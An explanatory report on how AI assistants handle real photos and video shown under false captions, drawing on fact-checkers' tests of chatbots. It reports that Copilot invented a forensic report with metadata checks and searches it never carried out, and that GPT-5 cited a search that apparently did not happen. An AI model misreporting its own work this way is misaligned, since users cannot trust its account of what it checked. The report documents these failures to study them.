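# How AI assistants should verify real media presented with a false context

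## What miscaptioned media is and what the user is asking

In late August 2026, an X user posted a video of an elephant rescuing a man and presented it as footage of the August 26 flooding in Nepal. The rescue was real, but *Fact Check* (2026), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, places it in India more than two weeks earlier.

Miscaptioned media is authentic photos, video or audio presented with a false claim about the event, place, time or people. Researchers also call it "out-of-context" media. Authentic here means only that the material came from a camera or microphone, not from AI, and that nobody has altered it since. The material's true context is who recorded it, where, when and why, and what event it shows. People now ask AI assistants whether such media is real, and to answer well, an assistant needs to know what can be wrong with an unaltered recording.

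### What a caption can get wrong

Sometimes the caption gives the wrong place. In October 2026 people shared a video of street vendors in Madrid, with designer bags and football shirts laid out for sale, as evidence that looters were selling goods stolen during unrest in France. *Video shows street vendors in Spain, not people selling items looted* (2026), from the British charity Full Fact, corrected the location. Sometimes the date is wrong, and the footage is older than the event. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) deals with a clip of fast-moving red lights that users had tied to an incident on November 13 at RAF Lakenheath, a US air base in Suffolk. A caption can also misidentify the event, as in Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026).

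In the simplest case, "wrong people" means that a caption misidentifies the person shown. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026), a classification of misleading image posts on X, puts misnamed brands and objects in the same category. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), an older survey of fact-checked claims carried out at Google with several fact-checking organisations, gives the example of a picture of a chickadee figurine that someone had passed off as the smallest bird in the world.

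Exaggerated scale is harder to identify, because the place, date and event may all be right. Borenstein and colleagues illustrate it with an invented post about thousands of people demanding a president's resignation, above a genuine photo of a protest that drew a few hundred. They class this as a "slanted" image, separate from "mismatch", their term for a wrong identity, time, place or event. Real cases can involve both. On October 6, 2026 an X user posted video of a mass rally as that month's protests in Greece. There were protests in Greece that day, against a visit by the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. But the rally in the video took place on February 28, 2025, the second anniversary of a deadly train crash, according to a second Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026). The post therefore gave the wrong date and also attributed a huge crowd to a different protest.

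In a misleading cut, someone trims or reorders genuine footage so that it misrepresents what happened, for example by showing an answer without the question or the second shove without the first. Neither classification has a category for this, since both focus on still images. It also doesn't quite fit the definition, because although a camera recorded every frame, the edit has changed the recording.

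These kinds overlap. The elephant clip, for example, had the wrong place, date and event. Dufour and colleagues let their human raters choose more than one kind. Borenstein and colleagues used an AI model that could choose only one kind per image and was told to choose "place" whenever place and time were both wrong. Compared with the human labels, the model found only 16% of the wrong-date cases, which Borenstein and colleagues think the instruction may explain. Counts of each kind may therefore be unreliable. About 40% of the false contexts in the older survey also fitted none of its named kinds. An assistant should therefore check place, date, event and people separately, without first deciding which kind of miscaptioning it is dealing with.

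The false caption may be written on the image itself instead of in the post's text. Dufour and colleagues were surprised to find this in most of their false-context cases. Anyone who reshares such an image also reshares the claim, and an assistant that reads only the post's text will miss it.

### Two questions in "is this real?"

Someone who asks "is this real?" about the elephant clip could be asking whether a camera recorded it or whether it shows the floods in Nepal. The footage is real, but it doesn't show those floods. An assistant that replies "yes, this is a real video" is correct but leaves the user more confident in the false caption.

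Users who ask whether a piece of media is real are probably often asking both whether the file is authentic and whether its caption is true, without having separated the two questions. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok, the AI assistant built into X, and found that 79.8% of the prompts were replies within an existing thread. The user is therefore usually looking at a post, with its caption and its argument, rather than at a file alone. An answer that covers only the file misses the more important question.

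The two answers can also differ when a picture is AI-generated but honestly labeled. Such a picture misleads nobody, so *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a test set for automated fact-checking, scores authenticity and context separately and leaves authenticity out of a claim's overall score. A wrong answer on authenticity can also lead people to reject a true caption. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), an NPR report, describes how users believed ChatGPT when it said a photo of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles was fake, although forensic specialists were able to authenticate it.

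Some of the checking tools companies now offer focus on authenticity. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the tool in its Gemini app looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's models add to their output, and for Content Credentials, a record of a file's origin and history that can be attached to it. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* suggests questions like "Is this AI-generated?" Finding no watermark rules out little beyond Google's models, and it has no bearing on whether the river is in Nepal. Content Credentials could help more if they include a date or place and are still attached to the file.

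### What it takes to check the caption

As Dufour and colleagues point out, a false caption typically leaves no forensic trace in the image, because often nobody has manipulated anything. Most of the evidence that exposes it is outside the image, in conflicts between different accounts of the same picture and in the order in which those accounts appeared.

Investigators check for a false context by tracing the material's provenance, the history of the file from its recording through its first publication to the copy in hand. The most useful find is an earlier copy, the same image or clip published before the post in question. One earlier copy can be enough to disprove a caption. For example, if footage of a fire was already online in 2020, it can't show a missile strike in 2026. Investigators usually find earlier copies with reverse image search, which takes an image instead of words and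 returns pages containing the same or similar images.

When no earlier copy turns up, investigators can use slower methods. Geolocation is working out where footage was recorded by studying what it shows, such as a skyline, a road sign or the shape of a hill, and usually comparing it with maps and other pictures. Chronolocation is working out when it was recorded. An investigator might measure shadows, or compare the weather in the clip with records for the day in the caption.

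An assistant without search tools can do only a small part of this verification. It can describe the scene, read any visible text and compare both with the caption. Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that chatbots are good at recognising objects and patterns, including the building styles and car types typical of a place. If every shop sign in a supposed Paris street is in Spanish, the assistant should tell the user.

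But clues of this sort can disprove a caption more easily than they can confirm it. A street that looks French could be in any number of French towns, in any recent year, and a clip of a flooded river doesn't show that it is two weeks old. A model may recognise a well-known picture from its training data, but that doesn't help with footage that surfaced or acquired its false caption after training ended, which is where most people need help.

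Rothermel and colleagues measured how much search adds, using claims from the first quarter of 2026, later than the training data of every model they tested. They scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct rating on a scale from −1 to +1, so lower is better. On claims with images, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.451 from memory and the image alone, and 0.134 with web search. OpenAI's much older GPT-4o went from 1.050 to 1.141, slightly worse, so access to a search engine is no use to a model that handles the results badly. (The figures cover all claims with images, miscaptioned or not.)

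Without search, an assistant can honestly report only what is visible and whether anything clashes with the caption. It should add that it has not looked for earlier copies and so cannot confirm the date or the event. It should not name a war or city just because it seems plausible. Full Fact, which in 2026 began testing chatbots on claims before publishing its own articles about them, found that models attributed footage to Iran or Israel when it came from neither.

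### How common it is, and how many people ask

The best-known figures come from a survey by Dufour and colleagues, whose raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks, with data collection ending in November 2023. About 80% of the recent claims relied on images, video or audio. Among images that misled through some manipulation, false context was the most common method at every point with enough data. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites the survey for the finding that out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023.

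That figure is now out of date. AI-generated images were rare in the survey until the spring of 2023 and were rising fast when it ended. In the much larger pool of fact checks from which Rothermel and colleagues built their test set, AI-generated media passed 25% of claims by the last quarter of 2025, while the share of unaltered media fell. The two percentages have different denominators, so subtracting the second from the first doesn't give the current share of miscaptioned media. But the rise in AI-generated media means that an assistant now has to check whether a suspicious picture is authentic as well as whether its caption is accurate.

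The ranking also depends on who selects the cases. Borenstein and colleagues classified 26,979 posts that had drawn Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers on X write for one another. Slanted images were the most common type, with over 7,000 posts, followed by decorative images and then mismatches. When the team ran the same procedure on 3,629 cases from the older survey, all chosen by professional fact-checkers, mismatches came first. Decorative images were bound to rank lower there because the team had kept only cases in which the image did some of the misleading. In both collections, mismatches were unusually frequent in posts about armed conflict. All of these sources cover only what somebody thought worth correcting, so they don't measure what people see in their feeds.

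Demand for checking is easier to document. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact checks to the bots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two. (Another version of their paper gives about 1.56 million.) Bobek and colleagues, who sampled prompts in all languages from March to May 2025, put verification at 17.8% of Grok's use. Their category includes both "Is this true?" and "Is this real?" Different definitions and samples probably explain part of the gap between the two percentages.

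There is less evidence from outside X. The annual survey of news habits by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide. The Decoder reports from the same survey that 33% of these users check the reliability of news sources with chatbots. Google says people have used its SynthID checks 50 million times since the feature came to Gemini, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. Those checks test authenticity, but many of the users may also have wanted to know whether the caption was accurate.

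None of these studies counted questions about miscaptioned footage specifically. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) comes closest. It collected 47,899 queries to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% sample, so the full number would be close to 480,000. Only 5% of the queries that Grok answered were disputes over whether an image or video was authentic, while 89.8% were over whether a claim was true. But the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct" and left out "is this real", so they must have missed many questions about pictures. A query about real footage under a false caption could also easily be counted in the 89.8%, because the dispute is over the claim.

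Wack and Warren also report that where Grok gave a clear verdict on posts users had questioned, it rated 51.4% of them true. Grok makes mistakes, but when the researchers gave Perplexity a sample of the same posts, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts it could check and 79.8% of the "false" ones. Around half the time, users seem to be questioning something accurate, and the helpful reply is that the caption is accurate.

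## How chatbots have failed at this task

In 2025 researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed seven chatbots ten photographs of news events and asked whether each was real and what its location, date and source were. Photojournalists from major news organisations had taken the photos, which had appeared widely in the press, so a fact-checker could have answered fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) correctly identified the location, date and photographer, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025).

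The seven chatbots tested were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, one running o4-mini-high and the other GPT-5, which came out in time for a rerun. GPT-5 did best, getting just over a quarter of its answers fully right.

That standard is stricter than most users need. Someone who wonders whether a photo shows the floods in Valencia doesn't need the photographer's name, and the models identified the place correctly most often, then the date, then the photographer. But the photos were easy to trace. The researchers also attached no false captions, so they tested whether a chatbot can recover a photo's true context, not whether it notices a false caption. A chatbot that can't recover the context will often have to guess whether the caption is false.

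### Why the photo searches went wrong

A reverse image search engine turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matching fingerprints in its database. Most of the chatbots instead described the photo in words, searched the web for those words, and refined the search until they had an answer. But many photos fit the same description. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mistook a house in Morocco damaged by the September 2023 earthquake for one in Kharkiv hit by Russian shelling, because "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

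This method can work. Given an Associated Press photo of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity's Pro Search picked out a European number plate, southern European stonework and muddy brown water, searched for floods that matched, and correctly identified the place, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photos it got right.

Grok had much the same clues from the same photo, but it gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" shirt. It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, then settled on floods in the Italian city because the other clues pointed to Europe. Few human fact-checkers would make that mistake, because people wear shirts from places they don't live in. A number plate or a road sign is better evidence of location.

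The researchers also saw errors build on one another when models relied on earlier guesses they had never checked. Once a model got the place wrong, it usually went on to look for the date and photographer of the wrong event. Most of the models recognised the Vatican in a picture of Pope Leo XIV but named one of his predecessors, and so got the date wrong too. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data contained far more photos of earlier popes.

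Every model called at least one of the real photos AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six of the ten. The models often justified this by claiming that the news media had never published the picture. GPT-5, for example, called a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza synthetic, saying that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it at any reputable outlet. But failing to find an earlier copy is evidence only if the search would probably have found one if it existed, and a search by text description often wouldn't. Some models labeled a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real.

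Copilot produced the worst answer. Asked about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, it returned a forensic report listing EXIF metadata (the details a camera stores in a file), searches on three reverse image engines, an analysis of shadows and a check of US copyright records. The file was a screenshot and had no EXIF metadata. The report concluded that the photo showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and that John Smith took it on June 23, 2025. A reader who doesn't know the picture can't tell such a report from a real one, and only a record of the model's tool calls would show that it was fake.

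Chatbots rarely invent that much, but they often name no source a reader could check. In Wack and Warren's sample of Grok's replies from early 2026, 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unspecified reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no support.

Better tools would fix some of these failures. GPT-5 seemed to run a real reverse image search only sometimes, returning URLs of pages that contained the photo. The researchers think these searches partly explain its higher score. Turning on the slower "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking" modes made the chatbots more willing to answer but not necessarily more accurate.

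### Full Fact's questions before and after publication

The Tow Center used photos that had already been published many times. Users more often ask about footage that is only hours or days old, before any fact-checker has written about it. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing chatbots at that stage. Just before publishing a fact check, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Full Fact asked again after publication to see whether the answers improved.

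Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 of them before publication and six after. Each item on its list is a claim and can cover several models. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare with the Tow Center's 5% success rate.

Many of the errors involve AI-generated pictures that a chatbot accepted as real, or claims with no picture at all. Eleven of the 33 earlier items are real media that a chatbot put in the wrong place, time or event, or called fake. The count would be 12 if it included a scene from an Egyptian television drama that ChatGPT took for footage of an Israeli soldier. Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian attack. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a "Unite the Kingdom" march from September 2025 for the one held in London in May 2026, which is an easy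 error to make because the movement's marches look similar.

In other cases, models each gave a different wrong origin for the same picture. Grok described a traffic jam in Armenia as people trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the 2023 Burning Man festival in Nevada. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a Corpus Christi procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed it in Poland but described the people as protesting farmers. A model that rightly doubts one story about a picture can therefore still mislead the user by supplying another false one.

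Once Full Fact had published a fact check, the chatbots usually had a source to find, and some cited it. All the models that had mistaken a Green Party candidate's Bengali-language campaign video for an election celebration corrected themselves. Of the six errors made after publication, five were repeats and one was new. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the two repeated errors that involved miscaptioned media. It again mistook the 2025 march for the 2026 one and called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.

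OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its API, which software developers use to access its models, and so had not tested the ChatGPT that most people use. It added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that Gemini "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google's staff tested them on the Gemini website. X did not respond.

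OpenAI's point about links matters most for miscaptioned media. If a model couldn't open the post, it never saw the footage, and its wrong answer is little evidence of how well it can examine a video. But it should then say that it couldn't view the video. Whatever the cause of its error, ChatGPT instead invented a match between a clip of a fire in Glasgow and footage it said an Israeli outlet had posted in October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv.

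The objection about the API is also fair. The consumer apps may search more or work under different instructions, so Full Fact's results don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers. Google's complaint about old models is weaker. It applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was from Google's newest generation at the time, and it made mistakes on five of the 11 miscaptioned items. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online for Gemini to find, so the retest is more like Full Fact's second round of questions than its first.

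### True captions that Grok rejected

Many posts that users question seem to be accurate, so a chatbot can do as much harm by rejecting a true caption as by accepting a false one. The clearest cases involve photographs of hungry children in Gaza in the summer of 2025.

On July 26, 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl begging for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. When X users asked Grok about the picture, it said the girl was a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State near Mount Sinjar, Iraq, on August 10, 2014. Under a post by US Senator Bernie Sanders, Grok also told a user that pictures of a malnourished boy and his mother came from a hospital in Yemen in 2016. An Associated Press photographer had taken the picture of two-year-old Yazan and his mother in Gaza's Shati refugee camp in July 2025. Deutsche Welle's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids*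 (2025) traced the girl's photo to the agency with a Google reverse image search.

A few days later, Grok made a similar mistake with a photo of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, which Omar al-Qattaa had taken for the French news agency AFP on August 2. Grok said it showed Amal Hussain, a Yemeni child, in 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that when AFP's reporters tried Le Chat, it also said the photo was from Yemen. Le Chat's developer, the French company Mistral, trains it partly on AFP's articles.

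These answers led X users to accuse people who had told the truth. Some accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, of spreading disinformation because he had posted the picture of Mariam. Others accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation over another of al-Qattaa's photos, which Grok had also said was from Yemen.

In one reply, Grok wrongly credited the photo of the girl at the kitchen to Reuters photographer Rodi Said and wrongly dated it August 11, 2014, a day later than in the reply that Deutsche Welle quotes. Dirga (2025), writing for the Australian news agency AAP in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, checked Said's work. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees that month, including a girl of similar age and features, but none of the pictures matched. Grok may have mistaken a resemblance for a match, although nobody outside the company can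 confirm how it arrived at the name. An investigator would put the two pictures side by side and see that they show different scenes.

Correcting Grok had little lasting effect. After other users objected, it posted on July 28 that the photo was Hana's, that it came from Gaza and that no match from 2014 existed. The next day it again told a user that the girl was a Yazidi in Iraq. It switched between answers in the same way about Mariam's picture. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot doesn't change its training data. A correction in one conversation may therefore not reach the next user who asks.

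Adam Berry, an AI specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, offered AAP two possible explanations. Under its published instructions at the time, Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which could have made it discount the agencies that had taken the pictures. Berry also thought Grok had learned what a fact check looks like but was not necessarily carrying one out. That fits the pattern of errors, since "this is an old photo from another war" is among fact-checkers' most common findings. A model trained on thousands of such articles may produce the same finding for a new photo.

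Grok misidentified real footage of later news events. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, it described a verified clip of a man disarming an attacker as an old video of someone climbing a palm tree, according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). It also said that protest footage the US broadcaster MSNBC aired in October 2025 was from 2017, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025).

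In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, a real video from Tehran showed fire running along the drainage channels of a boulevard. Grok told users that the video showed the 2017 Skirball wildfire in Los Angeles. Users added corrections and supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Grok replied that it had checked again and that the clip still matched the California fire, with "edited Persian signs". The signs were good evidence that the video came from Iran, but Grok dismissed them as edited and kept its first answer.

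### Different answers to the same question

Journalists picked out each of these cases because Grok was wrong. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives a better idea of how much Grok's answers varied. The lab collected Grok's posts from June 12 to 15, 2025, the first days of an earlier war between Israel and Iran. A classifier built on GPT-4.1 marked nearly 130,000 of about 450,000 posts as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

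The researchers examined one video of a wrecked airport, which its uploader presented as real footage from Tel Aviv. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said it showed damage at a different airport. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other. Grok also reported seeing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, when the only visible text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

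The video was AI-generated rather than real footage with a false caption, so the 31% doesn't apply to it. But the same thing can happen with real footage. Someone who asks once sees only one of the possible answers and can't tell how much the others vary. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still treated the footage as real. Much of the improvement therefore came from people who had already checked the video.

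DFRLab also saw Grok draw a wrong conclusion from accurate sources. When asked about a different AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate news reports of Iranian strikes and concluded that the video was authentic. The reports were evidence that strikes had happened, but not that the video showed them. A chatbot can make the same mistake when someone attaches old footage to a real event. Grok did better on a rumour that involved no footage, which claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it couldn't verify the claim.

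The wording or language of a question can also change the answer. In *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh (2026) reviewed how Grok handled pictures from the 2026 war. The site mentions inconsistent answers in Persian and English in its headline summary, but its only worked example compares English with Arabic. When a user asked in English about a video of missiles falling like rain, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When someone asked in Arabic, Grok answered that the video came from Gaza and had nothing to do with Iran. Both answers were wrong because the video was AI-generated.

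The review also covers Grok's errors with real footage. Grok attributed videos of the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. RTÉ reports that another reply misidentified footage from the school as coming from Kabul in 2021. Grok also identified photos of the victims' graves as taken in Jakarta, then gave other users a different explanation of the same photos. Accounts loyal to the Iranian government were sharing old footage of an Israeli strike on Gaza as damage in Israel, and Grok identified it as recent footage from Tehran.

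Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. Factnameh and a partner organisation, Gazzetta, had audited five language models and found that some, but not all, adopt a question's vocabulary and assumptions. Mahadevan advises users to ask narrow questions about what is visible, such as which signs or number plates the model can read, instead of "Is this real?" This is sensible, but few people will do it in the middle of an argument on X, so it would be better for the assistant to take the broad question and describe the picture for itself before it considers the caption.

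The review uses selected examples and doesn't count answers, so it can't show how much difference language makes on average. A proper test would give a model the same footage and question many times in each language.

### What the newer tests cover

The companies have since replaced the models in these tests. The Tow Center and DFRLab studied chatbots from mid-2025. Full Fact used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, as well as ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, without choosing particular versions of the last two. Today's models may do considerably better, but not necessarily at every skill. GPT-5 came first in the Tow Center's test, but the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported that it was a considerable step down when the investigative group Bellingcat asked 24 models to work out where photos came from.

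Some recent results are encouraging. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an August 2026 test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, which used false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Even the older Grok-3 did fairly well on ordinary posts. Wack and Warren cite a comparison by Renault and colleagues in which it agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

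AI models have also become better at recognising AI-generated pictures. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), leading models judged 198 images more accurately than the human participants, but their stated confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right than the participants' was. The researchers told the models to judge only the visible content, so the experiment did not test how they handle captions.

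The main new test from autumn 2026 is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics such as voter ID and asylum support but not on images. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, and some answered the same question inconsistently.

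None of these newer tests gives a current model real footage with a false caption and checks both its verdict and the origin it gives for the footage. The test by Rothermel and colleagues comes closest, but it mixes miscaptioned pictures with other kinds. The older failures therefore suggest what to test for, but they are not a good estimate of how often today's assistants go wrong.

| Failure | Example | Reported by |
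|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false caption | Grok said a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv | Full Fact |
| Rejects a true caption | Grok said a girl in Gaza in 2025 was a Yazidi in Iraq in 2014 | Dirga |
| Calls real footage AI-generated | ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so with six of ten news photos | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Invents a match or a method | Copilot listed searches and metadata checks it had not carried out | Columbia Journalism Review |
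| Contradicts itself | Grok both confirmed and denied damage to an airport within one minute | DFRLab |

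## Splitting the caption into claims and recovering the true context first

Grok took reports of real strikes on Tel Aviv as proof that an AI-generated video was authentic. An assistant is less likely to make this mistake if it first lists every claim in the caption and then checks each one separately.

### Listing the claims

A caption can make claims about the event, place, date, people, scale and cause. It also claims, usually without saying so, that this footage shows the event. *MERIT* (2025) uses one module to judge whether an image depicts the specific event in a headline and another to search the web for evidence that the event happened. The first module can answer "partial" when the picture is related to the headline but nothing confirms the specifics, which is often the most that a photo of a flooded street under a caption about a flood can support.

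Checking the event first is usually quickest. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists last updated in 2019, gives the example of a video of long queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport. A journalist should find out whether anyone has reported problems at the airport before looking into who filmed the video. This works less well with breaking news, when a video may be the first evidence of the event.

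*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) describes a system that splits each post into at most six short claims. For each claim, a model records the people, places and dates involved, and whether the claim comes from the text or the picture. It treats a date or place as seen in the picture only if it is visible there. It also marks a claim as "material" if contradicting it would change what the post leads people to believe about the picture. For example, the year is material when someone passes off an old flood as this week's, but an error of a few hours may not be.

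A system can reject a caption if evidence decisively contradicts one material claim, but to accept it, the system needs evidence for every material claim and for the link between the picture and the event. Ni illustrates this with a real aerial picture of flooding and an invented caption about a 2025 flood in "City A". A news report of a flood in City A doesn't show whether the caption is true, because it doesn't mention the picture. But a record that Japan's mapping agency photographed the scene in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018 disproves the caption, whether or not City A flooded.

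Ni also tested the system without the splitting step. It then recognised 79.6% of the cases with insufficient evidence, down from 85.2%. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, fell from 78.5% to 75.1% in a test that included damaged and misleading evidence. These differences favour splitting, but they are modest and Ni gives no margins of error.

It can be hard to work out what a post claims. Dufour and colleagues found that false contexts are often implied, leaving the viewer to draw a conclusion from several pictures and some text. In *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) asked models to extract the claim from a screenshot of a post. Of 50 claims Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted, 38 were accurate, nine lacked some outside knowledge and three were wrong because the model missed sarcasm. Such errors also make the verdict less accurate. GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell from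 71.9% to 61.7% when it worked from extracted claims instead of the correct ones. An assistant should therefore tell the user in a sentence what it thinks the post is claiming, so that the user can correct it.

### One caption as a table of claims

*"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) gives the example of a photo that people shared as showing an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021. The table below uses a longer, invented caption for the same photo: "An Indian plane carries 800 people fleeing the Taliban out of Kabul in August 2021."

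| Claim | Is the caption false if this is wrong? | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India flew people out of Kabul that month | Yes | News reports or official records of the flights | Records that rule out any such flight |
| This photo shows one of those flights | Yes | The photographer's account, or other pictures of the same cabin on that flight | An earlier copy that a reliable source ties to another flight |
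| The place is Kabul | Yes | The photographer's record of the location | A reliable record of a different location |
| The date is August 2021 | Yes | An original file from that month, backed by a witness | Any copy published before that month |
| The plane is Indian | Yes | Markings or fittings that match an Indian aircraft | Another air force's markings or uniforms |
| There are 800 people on board | Only if the number is far off | A passenger count from the crew | A count showing far fewer |
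| They are fleeing the Taliban | Yes | Interviews with passengers | Evidence that they were travelling for another reason |

Fact-checkers traced the photo to a US plane in the Philippines in 2013. The date alone refutes the caption, so nobody needs to count the passengers. News reports of Indian evacuation flights would support the first row of the table but not the second.

If time is short, the date and the event are good details to check first. The COVE paper, by Tonglet and colleagues, cites a survey by Dufour and colleagues for how often false captions get each detail wrong: about 25% each for the date and the event, about 18% for the place, and about 15% for people and things together.

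The list also helps the assistant decide what to ask the user for. If the user has sent a screenshot, the original link could provide the full wording, the account and the time of posting. If a clip starts or stops abruptly, the assistant should ask for the full version. GIJN tells journalists to assume that such material is inaccurate, cut, or reposted with a different context. That assumption is a good reason to look for the original, but it shouldn't make an assistant lean towards "false", since around half the posts that people question on X seem to be accurate.

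A better copy may make a sign or number plate legible. The original file may also contain the date and coordinates, which most social media platforms remove, so First Draft advises journalists to ask the uploader to email it. But many users have only the post they saw. The assistant should ask only for things that could change the answer and start working with what it already has.

### The five questions fact-checkers ask

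To find the true context, fact-checkers ask whether anyone has used an image before, who made it, and when, where and why. First Draft calls these questions the five pillars of verification and puts previous use first. If the copy they are checking isn't the original, the name, date and place attached to it may belong to someone who merely reposted it.

The other questions are easy to answer wrongly from the post alone. The person who posted a video may not have recorded it, as when an eyewitness in Cairo sends it to a friend in Paris who posts it. A post's timestamp gives the time of upload, not of recording, and a location tag can be wrong. The guide calls motive nearly impossible to verify, since even asking the person may not reveal the truth.

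Knowing roughly why someone took a picture can explain what it shows. One photo that circulated as a scene from the civil war in northern Ethiopia did show soldiers in that country, but they were training in a joint exercise by US and Ethiopian troops. The news outlet Addis Standard had posted the photo in August 2019, before the war began.

The photos from Ethiopia and the Philippines are in 5Pils, a dataset that Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych built around the five questions. It contains 1,676 images from articles published between 2019 and 2023 by Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan. GPT-4 extracted the answers from the articles. Three students checked the answers for 50 images and, by majority vote, judged 94% to 100% of the answers correct, depending on the question. For 87% of the images, the fact-checkers had answered at least three of the five questions.

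The researchers then built a simple system to answer the questions. It could not use other organisations' fact checks or anything published after the fact check in question. It used one reverse image search engine, which found usable pages for only 66.2% of the images known to have earlier copies. The best model gave the exact date 7.6% of the time.

On a sample of 100 images, 31.9% of GPT-4's answers were at least partly correct, and another 20.4% rightly reported that the evidence was insufficient. Another 17.9% were wrong and based on irrelevant evidence, and 10.2% reported insufficient evidence when there was enough. For example, one page identified a picture as the coronation of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in central Africa. GPT-4 left the date blank, although anyone who knows the event can look up its date.

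### Why the true context comes before the verdict

An assistant should trace the picture's own history before searching for pages that agree or disagree with the caption. If it starts with the caption, the caption determines what it looks for, and many pages may repeat a popular false caption. First Draft warns that people who become attached to one theory about where something came from can miss evidence against it. Starting with the picture's history reduces this risk and lets the assistant tell the user what the picture does show, instead of replacing a false story with a guess.

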